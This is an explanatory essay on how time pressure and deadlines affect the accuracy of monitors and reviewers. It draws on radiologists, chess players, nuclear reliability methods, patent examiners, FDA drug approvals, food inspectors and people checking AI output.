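According to *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy*, telling people to be fast or accurate changes how far apart they set the bounds, while making the task harder changes the drift rate, v. The hurried screener in the table takes in evidence at the same rate as before but stops sooner, so their sensitivity (d′) falls from about 3.3 to 1.2. Their criterion (c) stays at zero because the two bounds are equally far from the starting point.

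The criterion also moves if the screener starts out leaning towards "no knife", as might happen when knives are rare. Suppose the starting point is a quarter of a unit closer to that bound. With the original bounds at 1.5, the screener catches 92% of knives and stops 3% of harmless bags, so c is about 0.25. With the bounds at 0.5, they catch 46% of knives and stop 10% of harmless bags, and c rises to about 0.69. The lean is the same, but the hurried screener collects less evidence that could overcome it. Advice can also create a lean. In van Rossum's *Under Pressure* (2025), a master's thesis with 74 participants, people leaned further towards agreeing with their adviser under some forms of time pressure.

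The model is a simplification even for quick choices. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* reports patterns that the model can't explain if hurrying changes only the bounds, so people in a hurry may also take in evidence differently. The model is an even rougher guide to work that takes minutes or hours, where people can save time in other ways.

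### Other ways to save time

Someone searching a large image has to decide when to stop looking, which researchers call search termination. Suppose a radiologist who examines a whole scan finds 90% of tumours and raises false alarms on 5% of healthy scans. If the radiologist stops after 70% of the scan, and tumours and false alarms are spread evenly across it, the detection rate falls to 63% and the false alarm rate to 3.5%. Sensitivity drops from about 2.9 to 2.1 and the criterion c rises from 0.18 to 0.74, although the radiologist judges each spot as well as before.

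Giving people more time doesn't guarantee that they will use it to search. In experiments by Wolfe's group, forcing people to respond more slowly didn't reduce the low-prevalence effect.

People under time pressure can also use fewer cues. The plant operator, for example, could save time by checking each gauge separately instead of comparing them, but would then miss the flow past the idle pump.

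Skipping a check can lead to more false alarms or more misses, depending on the check. If monitors stop taking a second look at suspicious items before reporting them, they raise more false alarms, but they also report more real signals, some of which they would have dismissed after a second look. They miss more if the check they skip is a second look at items they have already passed as harmless. On the Greeneville, the officer of the deck skipped a briefing in which someone might have mentioned the approaching ship.

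Finally, people can narrow their attention to the part of a display where they expect trouble.

The table shows how each shortcut should affect sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). The entries follow from the definitions of these two terms, not from experiments that measured each shortcut.

| Shortcut | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding on less evidence | Falls | Changes little, unless the monitor already leans one way |
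| Ending a search early | Falls | Rises |
| Using fewer cues | Falls if the dropped cues were informative | Could go either way |
| Not rechecking suspected signals | Falls | Falls |
| Not rechecking items passed as harmless | Falls | Rises |
| Narrowing attention | Falls at the edges, may rise in the centre | Rises at the edges |

A manager can't prevent every miss near a deadline by telling staff to report anything doubtful, because lowering their criterion doesn't help them find a tumour in a part of the scan that nobody looked at.

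### Radiologists reading at a faster speed

Experiments on simple choices do not show how much accuracy trained professionals lose when they hurry through real work. Radiology Monthly's *Significant Number Of Misses and Mistakes May Occur* (2015) describes a pilot study by Sokolovskaya and colleagues, who sorted 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis from a teaching hospital into four levels of complexity. They asked five experienced radiologists to each read 12 scans at their normal speed and a different 12 faster.

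At normal speed, the five radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 cases. At the faster speed they made 16 in 60, 2.7 times as many (p = 0.032), and four of the five did worse. If the readings are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 3 to 30 percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because only five people produced all the readings. They also read different scans at the two speeds, which could explain some of the difference.

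The study is good evidence that hurrying can cause serious misses, but a poor basis for estimating how many. Counts of misses also do not show whether the radiologists became less able to recognise abnormalities or wanted more evidence before reporting them. Applied Radiology's *The tradeoff dilemma* reports that the researchers recommended a larger study at several hospitals. The researchers also pointed out that radiologists under pressure can compensate, for instance by putting a complicated case aside until they are less tired.

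AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study of ordinary hospital work that seems at first to contradict the pilot. The study found no statistically significant difference in reading time between reports with discrepancies and control reports without them. Radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes on the CT reports with discrepancies and 25.0 minutes on the controls. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. However, the study had only 27 CT and 30 X-ray reports with discrepancies, and reading times varied a lot.

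These radiologists chose how long to spend on each scan, whereas those in the pilot had to read faster than normal. A radiologist may take longer over a difficult scan and still get it wrong, so reports with errors can take as long as correct ones even if rushing causes errors. Although the pilot was small, its design is better for estimating the effect of a time limit.

Larger studies might not agree. In a review of both sides of the argument, Muroff and Berlin found that many papers on reading speed relied on a few radiologists and a limited number of scans, according to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*

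### Time pressure in safety engineering

Engineers who assess the risk of a nuclear plant need to estimate how often hurried operators will fail, even if the evidence is thin. They use human reliability analysis, which assigns each task a probability of error and adjusts that probability for the conditions. Two widely used methods are SPAR-H, which the NRC uses, and HEART, which analysts also use in healthcare, rail and the oil industry.

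SPAR-H starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis, such as working out what an alarm means, and 0.001 for an action, such as operating a switch. The analyst then adjusts this with multipliers for up to eight factors, including the time available. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces the multipliers for time to THERP, a 1983 handbook that gives the probability that control-room staff will fail to diagnose a fault within various periods.

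| Time available in SPAR-H | Multiplier | Probability of a failed diagnosis | Matching period in THERP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inadequate | None, failure is certain | 1 | 1 minute |
| Barely adequate | 10 | 0.1 | 20 minutes |
| Nominal | 1 | 0.01 | 30 minutes |
| Extra | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 hour |
| Expansive | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 day |

Suppose an operator has barely enough time to find out why a tank is losing water, and is under high stress, for which the multiplier is 2. If everything else is normal, the probability of a wrong diagnosis is:

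0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2

The operator would fail one time in five. With nominal time and the same stress, the operator would fail one time in fifty (0.02). Under the NRC's step-by-step guide, the analyst then adjusts for earlier errors that make this one more likely and applies a minimum value.

This calculation may count the same problem twice, because having too little time is itself stressful. The first version of SPAR-H, from 1995, treated time, stress and complexity as a single factor, and the developers split it into three in 1999. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may overlap and that their effects may not multiply as the method assumes.

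The time multipliers also depend heavily on THERP. If THERP is right, an extra ten minutes, from 20 to 30, makes a failed diagnosis ten times less likely, and another half-hour makes it ten times less likely again. Real operators probably don't follow such round numbers for every kind of fault. The developers also used their own judgement to match THERP tasks to SPAR-H categories. Boring and Blackman warn that the method doesn't guarantee valid estimates, and recommend checking them against a plant's history and expert knowledge of the task.

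HEART gives the analyst more discretion. It has nine types of task, each with a basic error probability, and 38 conditions that can raise it. For a complex task that needs a lot of skill, the basic probability is 0.16, and time pressure can multiply it by up to 11, according to HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*. The maximum multiplier gives 1.76, but a probability can't exceed 1, so analysts treat failure as certain.

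An analyst who thinks the time pressure is less than extreme can apply only a share of the effect, p, by multiplying the baseline error probability by 1 + (11 − 1) × p. The resulting error probability is 0.32 at a tenth of the full effect and 0.8 at four-tenths, so analysts who disagree moderately about how rushed a task is could reach very different estimates.

Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, reviewed the research behind HEART, which Williams proposed in 1985. They assessed about 25,000 papers and found only 180 with usable error data. They kept the multiplier of 11 for time pressure and the original figures for 31 other conditions. They kept a figure if new evidence supported it or if nothing new challenged it, so a figure they kept may still be unconfirmed.

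The multiplier of 11 is also meant to be close to a worst case. The radiology pilot found a much smaller increase, of 2.7 times, although nobody knows how close those radiologists were to their maximum speed.

Bell and Williams also report that an interruption or distraction can multiply errors by up to 4, and that each team member beyond those the task needs multiplies them by 1.2. The 1.2 figure relies on three studies, the latest of which found that people were 1.29 times as likely to fail a driving test with an extra person present. HEART therefore treats time pressure as a much greater source of error than extra people, but this ranking is rough because the figures come from different tasks.

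Researchers can use simulators to compare such estimates with the behaviour of trained control-room crews. One international project did this with simulated ruptures of a steam generator tube, a fault that lets radioactive water leak out of a reactor's cooling system. Bell and Williams cite the project among studies that found HEART's assessments broadly correlated with known data. This gives some support to the method as a whole, but a method could rank easy and hard tasks correctly and still exaggerate the effect of time pressure.

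More recently, the NRC's IDHEAS-DATA project has compiled data on human error into 27 tables. One table covers the combined effects of several factors, which could help show when it is wrong to multiply their effects. Two others cover how long people need for a task, but they contain only a small part of the data collected.

### Whether experts keep their quality

The psychologist Gary Klein has argued that experienced people make decisions by recognising the situation as a familiar type, and rarely compare options. On his account, the first response that comes to mind is usually good enough, and recognition takes only seconds, so a deadline should do little harm to an expert's decisions.

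Chess is a convenient test of time pressure because players have ratings and play the same game at very different speeds. It also separates recognition from search, in which a player works through possible moves and replies. If strong players rely mainly on recognition, they should play nearly as well when they have no time to search.

In 1988 Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared chess moves from speed games with moves from normal games, and the loss of quality seemed small. However, Gobet reports a serious criticism of that study in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. Two grandmasters had judged the quality of the moves, and their ratings for normal games didn't distinguish masters from much weaker players. Ratings that missed such a large difference in skill could also have missed the effect of time pressure.

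In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Herbert Simon examined matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played four to eight strong opponents at once. He had much less time for each move but played only slightly below his usual rating. In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) question whether the drop was slight, since it was about 100 points, enough to take him from first in the world to around tenth.

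Bruce Burns studied blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, or about 7.5 seconds a move. Players' rankings in normal chess predicted their blitz rankings remarkably well, according to The Chess Drum. But the rankings would also match if blitz made everyone worse by the same amount. Van Harreveld and colleagues found that as games got faster, differences in skill predicted the winner less well, both online and in world championship matches. They concluded that slow thinking is at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

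Chabris and Hearst measured errors directly by checking grandmasters' moves with a computer. They counted a move as a blunder if it was worse than the computer's choice by the equivalent of one and a half pawns. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, with about three minutes a move, and 6.85 in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds a move.

Chabris and Hearst called this a substantial loss. Gobet replied that a 36% increase is modest when thinking time has fallen more than sixfold, and that players who depended on search should have suffered more. He also objected that their statistical test treated moves as independent, although one blunder can lead to another. But he also pointed out that top players lose more games through an accumulation of small errors than through blunders. This makes the harm from speed harder to dismiss, because the computer counted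 only large errors.

Either way, the increase is far below HEART's multiplier of 11. It is also well below the increase in the radiology pilot, which suggests that experts with a lot of practice can lose relatively little by hurrying, although they still lose something.

### Quick decisions and short deadlines

The most recent large study seems to favour quick decisions. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) found that professional chess players' faster moves were better on average, even after allowing for time pressure and the difficulty of the position. An earlier version, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), used more than 80,000 moves from almost 1,600 tournament games. The researchers left out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often memorise, and used a chess program to find the best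 move in every position.

The study also found that players made worse moves under greater time pressure. Both results can be true because the players chose how long to think. Players move quickly when they recognise a good move. If nothing looks right, they keep thinking and may still choose badly.

The drift-diffusion model produces this pattern without any change in the bounds. With a = 1.5 and a drift rate of 1, decisions take 1.36 units of time on average and are 95% accurate. With a harder problem, where the drift rate is 0.5, they take 1.91 units and are 82% accurate. Cutting these slower decisions short would make them even less accurate. Similarly, a manager who finds that the quickest screeners are the most accurate shouldn't conclude that everyone would improve by speeding up.

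The difficulty of a decision can affect error rates more than the time available. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) compared online chess positions by the share of available moves that were blunders. Players with 8 to 12 seconds left blundered less often than players with over a minute left in positions where that share was 20 percentage points higher. Extra time also reduced the blunder rate proportionally less in positions where more of the available moves were blunders. For the hardest cases, giving people who monitor systems more time may therefore help less than giving them a clearer display or a second opinion.

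Chess players have seen thousands of similar positions and usually find out quickly when a move was bad. Most people who monitor systems lack these advantages. A baggage screener may never see a real bomb, and a radiologist may not learn of a missed tumour for years, if ever. Klein's account is most convincing for situations that experts have met often and learned to recognise.

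## Deadlines in regulatory and professional review

A drug regulator has months to decide whether to approve a new drug, but the application can run to 100,000 pages, according to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020). Nobody can check all of it closely, so long before the last day, the deadline affects what reviewers choose to check.

Reviewers can face time pressure because their office gives them fewer hours for every case, or because they rush many cases just before a deadline despite having enough hours over the year. In both situations, the mistakes they make depend on the default verdict, the one that stands unless they find a reason to change it.

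### The default verdict

The US Patent and Trademark Office presumes that an application meets the legal requirements, so an examiner who can't find grounds for refusing it has to grant the patent. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) expected that examiners with too little time would therefore grant patents they should refuse.

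Other offices refuse an application unless the reviewer confirms that it is sound. Suppose that 30 of 100 applications have a serious flaw. A reviewer with enough time can find the flaw in 80% of the bad applications, or confirm that 80% of the good ones are sound. With half the time, both figures fall to 50%.

| Rule | Time | Flawed applications approved | Sound applications refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
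| Approve unless the reviewer finds a flaw | Full | 6 | 0 |
| Approve unless the reviewer finds a flaw | Half | 15 | 0 |
| Refuse unless the reviewer confirms it is sound | Full | 0 | 14 |
| Refuse unless the reviewer confirms it is sound | Half | 0 | 35 |

If a flaw counts as the signal, hurry lowers sensitivity under both rules. It also makes the reviewer look more lenient under the first rule and stricter under the second, even though their attitude to risk hasn't changed.

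A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective, so the legal default is refusal, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that in practice hurried regulators lean towards approval. Politicians and the press count approvals as output, and companies and patients protest at once when a regulator refuses a drug, whereas the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

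US patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to Frakes and Wasserman. The patent office expects experienced examiners to work faster, so each promotion cuts the time allowed by about 10 to 15%, and examiners at the top grade get roughly half as long as those at the bottom.

The researchers used data on 1.4 million applications. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that examiners at grade 14 of the federal pay scale had a grant rate 29% higher than those at grade 7. On its own, this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of time. The examiners who stay long enough to reach grade 14 may always have granted more patents, and experience may also make examiners more willing to grant them. Written Description (2014), in a discussion of the patent study, notes that Mark Lemley and Bhaven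 Sampat had already found that experienced examiners grant more, and that some of their results suggested this wasn't only because of who stays.

Frakes and Wasserman dealt with the first problem by following the same examiners through a series of promotions. This also helps with the second, because experience builds gradually while the hours allotted to each application drop on the day of promotion. After promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them.

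Later promotions reduce supervision as well as the time allowed, because senior examiners can issue decisions without a supervisor's signature. This is less of a problem at the junior grades, where a supervisor still signs.

It is harder to show that the extra patents were mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman found that they were of below-average quality, but the weakest patents an examiner grants would be below average even if the examiner had previously been too strict. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time reach the right answer on average. If so, the extra grants are mostly errors.

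They also estimated that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog. Doubling would only restore the most senior examiners to the hours they had as juniors, but it would give juniors far more time than any grade currently gets, so that part of the estimate is an extrapolation.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. The FDA agreed to review most standard applications within 12 months and "priority" drugs within six. After 1997 the standard deadline fell to 10 months. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law forces the agency to meet these deadlines. But missing too many could have cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees.

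In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce their numbers. Carpenter admitted some of the mistakes the agency had pointed out, but said the FDA's own records also contained errors and the study's conclusions held. According to the corrected figures in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*, the FDA approved 88 drugs near its deadlines between 1993 and 2005, and 15% of them, or about 13, later had a severe safety problem. With so few cases, reclassifying three or four could matter a good deal.

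In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) extended the analysis to a longer period. They first tested whether deadlines changed the timing of decisions, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting approval was eight times as likely to get it in the sixth month as in the fourth, and twelve times as likely as in the eighth. No such peak appeared before 1992. Approvals of standard drugs peaked in the twelfth month under a 12-month deadline. After the deadline changed to 10 months, they jumped in the tenth month, although the fall afterwards was less clear. These changes are hard to explain except by the deadlines.

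The researchers then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time. They used 337 drugs, all from the years when deadlines applied, and adjusted for the disease, the company's experience, the year, priority status and how many drugs already treated the disease. The confidence intervals here are calculated from the standard errors they report.

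| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US label | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Withdrawal of a dosage form, for any reason | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Drugs approved just before the deadline also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts. The second interval is wide because there were few withdrawals.

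After the 2008 study, FDA official Douglas Throckmorton pointed out that most new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The comparison group, made up of drugs approved at other times, may therefore be unusual. Drugs approved early may be easy cases, and those approved long after the deadline have often gone back to their makers for more data. Both kinds could be safer than average even if reviewers didn't rush the others.

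In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 extension leaves out obvious confounding factors and contains clear data errors. After correcting both, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also written to the journal in 2008 on the FDA's side of the dispute. This attempt at replication therefore came from people close to the agency, which doesn't make them wrong, just as the 2012 extension came from a team led by the original study's first author.

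The evidence that deadlines made approvals bunch together is therefore strong, but the evidence that the bunched approvals were less safe is disputed.

If hurry did reduce safety, it may have done so by affecting the dose and the label warnings, which regulators also decide, rather than by letting through drugs that the FDA should have refused. Regulators usually settle the label at the end of the review. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried about having too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors saw a risk of rushed labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs under the deadlines were less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers. The evidence that this was especially true of drugs approved just before a deadline is weaker, because the difference was significant in only one of their two models.

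The study covers only drugs that the FDA eventually approved. The FDA can also meet a deadline by refusing an application, which sends the work back to the company. It may have rushed some refusals too, which would have delayed useful drugs without showing up in these figures.

### Approvals in December

Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of rushing that formal deadlines could not explain. They collected approvals from authorities in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China, South Korea and elsewhere, and found that 18.6% came in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving and in Asian countries in the week before the Lunar New Year, but neither group showed a rise before the other's holiday.

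The researchers knew of no December quota at any of these authorities, and the FDA's financial year ends in September. They conclude that regulators like to finish pending work before a break. Companies' choice of launch dates could explain some of the international surge, because the date used for each drug outside the United States was when it was first registered or launched. But the surge in US approvals doesn't depend on launch dates.

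In both the United States and the European Union, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs, though the US figure is only borderline significant. In years when a larger share of approvals came in December, the drugs approved that month had even more adverse effects. The difference remained after adjusting for the size of the US market, which matters because drugs taken by more people get more reports.

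This is independent support for the idea behind the deadline studies, since it uses different dates, several regulators and other measures of safety, but it doesn't replicate their estimates.

One of the checks is ambiguous. Companies might time their submissions so that decisions on their riskiest drugs fall due in a busy December. To test this, the researchers looked at US drugs whose application dates implied a December decision and found that they had no more adverse effects than others, which is evidence against such timing. However, if a December due date makes December approval much more likely, rushed reviews should have led to more adverse effects among these drugs too. Either the due date is a poor predictor of the month of approval, or the rush did less harm than the main comparison suggests.

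### Food inspections at the end of a shift

Food inspectors work to a much shorter deadline, the end of the working day. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) analysed thousands of inspections, including 5,328 that were the inspector's first of the day and 3,618 that were the second. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants as the day goes on* reports that inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection in the day. They cited 5.1% fewer when an inspection risked prolonging their shift.

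The fall over the day could be due to tiredness. The effect of visits that may overrun is better evidence that inspectors want to finish, although these visits also come late in the day, when inspectors are most tired. In either case, the errors lean towards leniency partly because an inspector has to notice each violation and write it up, while a clean report takes no extra work.

Kitchens visited late may also differ from those visited early. An inspector who plans the day might leave the easy ones until last, and a kitchen may be tidier at five o'clock than during lunch. Ibanez and Toffel also found that inspectors cited more violations if the previous place they visited had been bad. This is harder to explain by differences between kitchens, because the condition of one kitchen shouldn't affect the next. The result shows that inspectors' strictness changes from visit to visit, but not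 that time pressure changes it.

The Counter notes that judges, by contrast, tend to get stricter later in the day. In the best-known study, Israeli parole boards granted fewer requests as each session went on and more again after a break. Refusal is the default because it leaves a prisoner where they are, and a tired board would drift towards it. But critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session, which could explain much of the pattern.

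### NASA's schedule and the Columbia accident

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during the launch and made a hole in the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, and some of them asked for military images of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, examined whether NASA's schedule had affected the managers' judgement.

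NASA had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. Several NASA employees told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board about the pressure without being asked. In October 2002, foam had hit one of Atlantis's booster rockets, coming from the same part of the tank as the foam that later struck Columbia. Managers let the next shuttle fly and gave engineers until December to explain the loss of foam. They later moved the deadline to February 2003, after Columbia was due to return.

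Columbia was in orbit for 16 days, so the managers had time to ask for pictures and were under little time pressure to decide. They were still under schedule pressure, because a finding that foam was dangerous could have grounded the shuttles and made the 2004 date impossible. If that pressure had an effect, it probably raised the amount of evidence managers wanted before they treated the strike as an emergency.

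The board also found that, although engineers would normally have to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, those who were worried during Columbia's flight had to show that it was unsafe. They could hardly do this without the pictures.

The board could establish from emails, minutes and schedules what managers knew and which tasks they postponed. It concluded that the 2004 date may well have influenced how they handled both foam strikes, but it couldn't establish what any one manager would have done without the date. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with available imagery, and all of those shuttles had survived. Managers had got used to treating foam as a maintenance problem years before NASA set the 2004 date, so they might have turned down the requested pictures anyway.

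### Whether the hurried cases were different

An inquiry into one accident has no comparison group. The statistical studies do, but they weren't randomized, so something other than hurry could explain each result.

| Other explanation | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- |
| Different people decide the hurried cases | Frakes and Wasserman follow the same examiners before and after promotion |
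| Regulators leave difficult drugs until the end of the year | Cohen and colleagues find that December's drugs were no more novel and hadn't been under review for longer |
| Companies time risky applications | Cohen and colleagues find no excess of adverse effects among drugs due in December |
| Drugs approved before a deadline treat different diseases or are more innovative | Carpenter and colleagues adjust for both and also compare matched drugs, but Schick and colleagues dispute the result |
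| Reviewers are tired and not short of time | Ibanez and Toffel look separately at inspections that may prolong the shift |

The patent study gives the most convincing evidence on the effect of less time per case, because the employer cuts the hours and the same person works under both conditions. The drug studies measure more important harms, but the cause of those harms is less certain. A stronger test would randomly assign longer or shorter deadlines to similar applications, which nobody seems to have tried with new drugs.

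### The costs of waiting

A slow review can harm people too. If a new drug would prevent 1,200 deaths a year, each month of delay means about 100 more deaths. Average FDA review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News. Drug companies' fees also paid for more staff, so the drop did not all come from hurrying.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed December reviews in the United States and European Union cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The lower figure is based on 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 adverse reports for a typical drug. A 20% increase in reports gives roughly 18,500 extra, of which 7.6% involve a death. But a report doesn't establish that the drug caused the death, and the estimate doesn't count the people the drugs helped. Cohen and colleagues accept that if regulators are generally too cautious, a laxer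 review could do more good than harm.

Even so, regulators have no good reason to be laxer in December than in May. Cohen and colleagues suggest capping the approvals in any month at twice the average of the previous 11, or giving drugs approved in a busy period a second look in January before they go on sale. Either measure would delay some useful drugs, the second by a few weeks.

Giving patent examiners more time would cost money. In a year with 500,000 applications, doubling the average of 19 hours per application would take another 9.5 million hours, or about 5,000 more full-time examiners. It may make more sense to spend extra hours on the applications where wrongly granting a patent would do the most damage.

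## Checking AI output under time pressure and accountability

Like patent examiners, people who check the output of AI systems often approve it unless they find a reason not to. A programmer merges an AI agent's code unless something looks wrong, and a teacher lets an AI system's grade stand unless there is a reason to change it. In both jobs, accepting the output is also the fastest option.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong recommendation, or missing a problem the machine failed to flag. If the AI's errors are treated as the signals in signal detection theory, correcting an error is a hit and overturning a correct answer is a false alarm. Many experiments report only how often people accept wrong answers, so they can't show whether time pressure lowers people's sensitivity to errors or makes their criterion for overruling the machine stricter.

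### The cost of catching an error

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 90 of them right. Accepting an answer takes 5 seconds and checking it takes 60. Someone who accepts everything finishes in just over eight minutes and lets ten errors through. Someone who checks everything takes 100 minutes. If they catch 80% of the errors and don't change any correct answers to wrong ones, they let two through. Catching those eight errors takes about 92 extra minutes, or about 11 and a half minutes each.

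If the AI gets 99 answers right, the same checking catches 0.8 errors on average, so finding each error takes nearly two hours. A person in a hurry loses nothing by accepting a correct answer, so skipping the checks becomes more tempting as the AI gets better. Skipping them may be sensible if an error does little harm. But the low-prevalence effect could also make people who do check miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

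### Errors missed without a deadline

People miss many AI errors even when nobody is hurrying them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a "silent" defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

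Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Repairing a defect also takes time, so this doesn't show that more time leads people to find more defects. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference.

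A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the comparison needs to be replicated.

Dissanayake and colleagues' evidence on time pressure comes from interviews with 12 regular users of AI, since the experiment didn't vary how much time people had. The interviewees said that when they were in a hurry, they cared more about finishing than about understanding how the AI had produced its output. One explained, "I am more mindless because I just need to get it done". Another said that when busy they might not realise they were doing this. Interviews show only what people remember doing, and people who don't notice their own lapses will probably report too few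 of them.

Experts also leave obvious errors in place. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, which made it easy to work out the fair grade. The fair grade was 8 for about half of the teachers and 2 for the rest. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from a colleague or an AI system, then asked what grade the exercise deserved.

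When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.59 if they thought an AI had, an error about 14% larger. Adjusting for differences between the teachers raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which the researchers report as a 22% larger error. When the 5 was too generous, the AI label had no significant effect (−0.11 points, −0.63 to 0.41), but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

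The presence of a grade mattered more than its source. The harsh grade was off by three points, and teachers left about half of that error in place whether they thought the grade came from a colleague or from an AI.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they saw it as capable. This explanation is doubtful, because teachers rated the AI as less capable than the colleague in both versions of the experiment. The researchers didn't test time pressure, which they say could either increase reliance on AI or make teachers trust their own judgement more.

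*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with an AI model, GPT-5-mini, on questions that ranged from science to spotting deception. The model got about 31% of the questions wrong, but people working alone correctly answered only some of those, equal to 8.9% of all questions. For the questions on which the model was least confident, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were right. Where they were wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which may be due to chance. The help mostly let people adopt correct answers, and there was little sign that it made them better at rejecting wrong ones.

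Professionals sometimes trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists underweighted AI predictions, and that seeing the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average.

### Shorter time limits

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Participants played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack. They had 15 seconds per decision in some blocks and 4 seconds in others, and worked both with and without AI recommendations. Some scenarios had an obvious answer. In others, an attack would kill enemy fighters but might also harm civilians, while holding back might endanger allied troops.

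The researchers expected the shorter time limit to make participants rely more on the AI and so change their decisions, but they report an effect on decisions only for the type of scenario. Participants attacked 96% of the time when an attack was clearly right, 2% when it was clearly wrong and 60% in the moral dilemmas.

This is a weak test of reliance because the researchers analysed how often people attacked, not how often they followed bad advice. If time pressure made participants more likely to follow the AI's wrong advice, both to attack and to hold back, the two effects could cancel out in the attack rate. The reported statistics also imply that this analysis included only about 28 of the 36 participants.

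Participants said they felt less responsible when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their ratings averaged 71 with 4 seconds and 73 with 15, a statistically significant but very small difference. AI advice had a larger effect, lowering the average from 75 to 69.

Salatino and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions and could accept or reject automated advice. Participants detected fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds for each decision than when they had 25.

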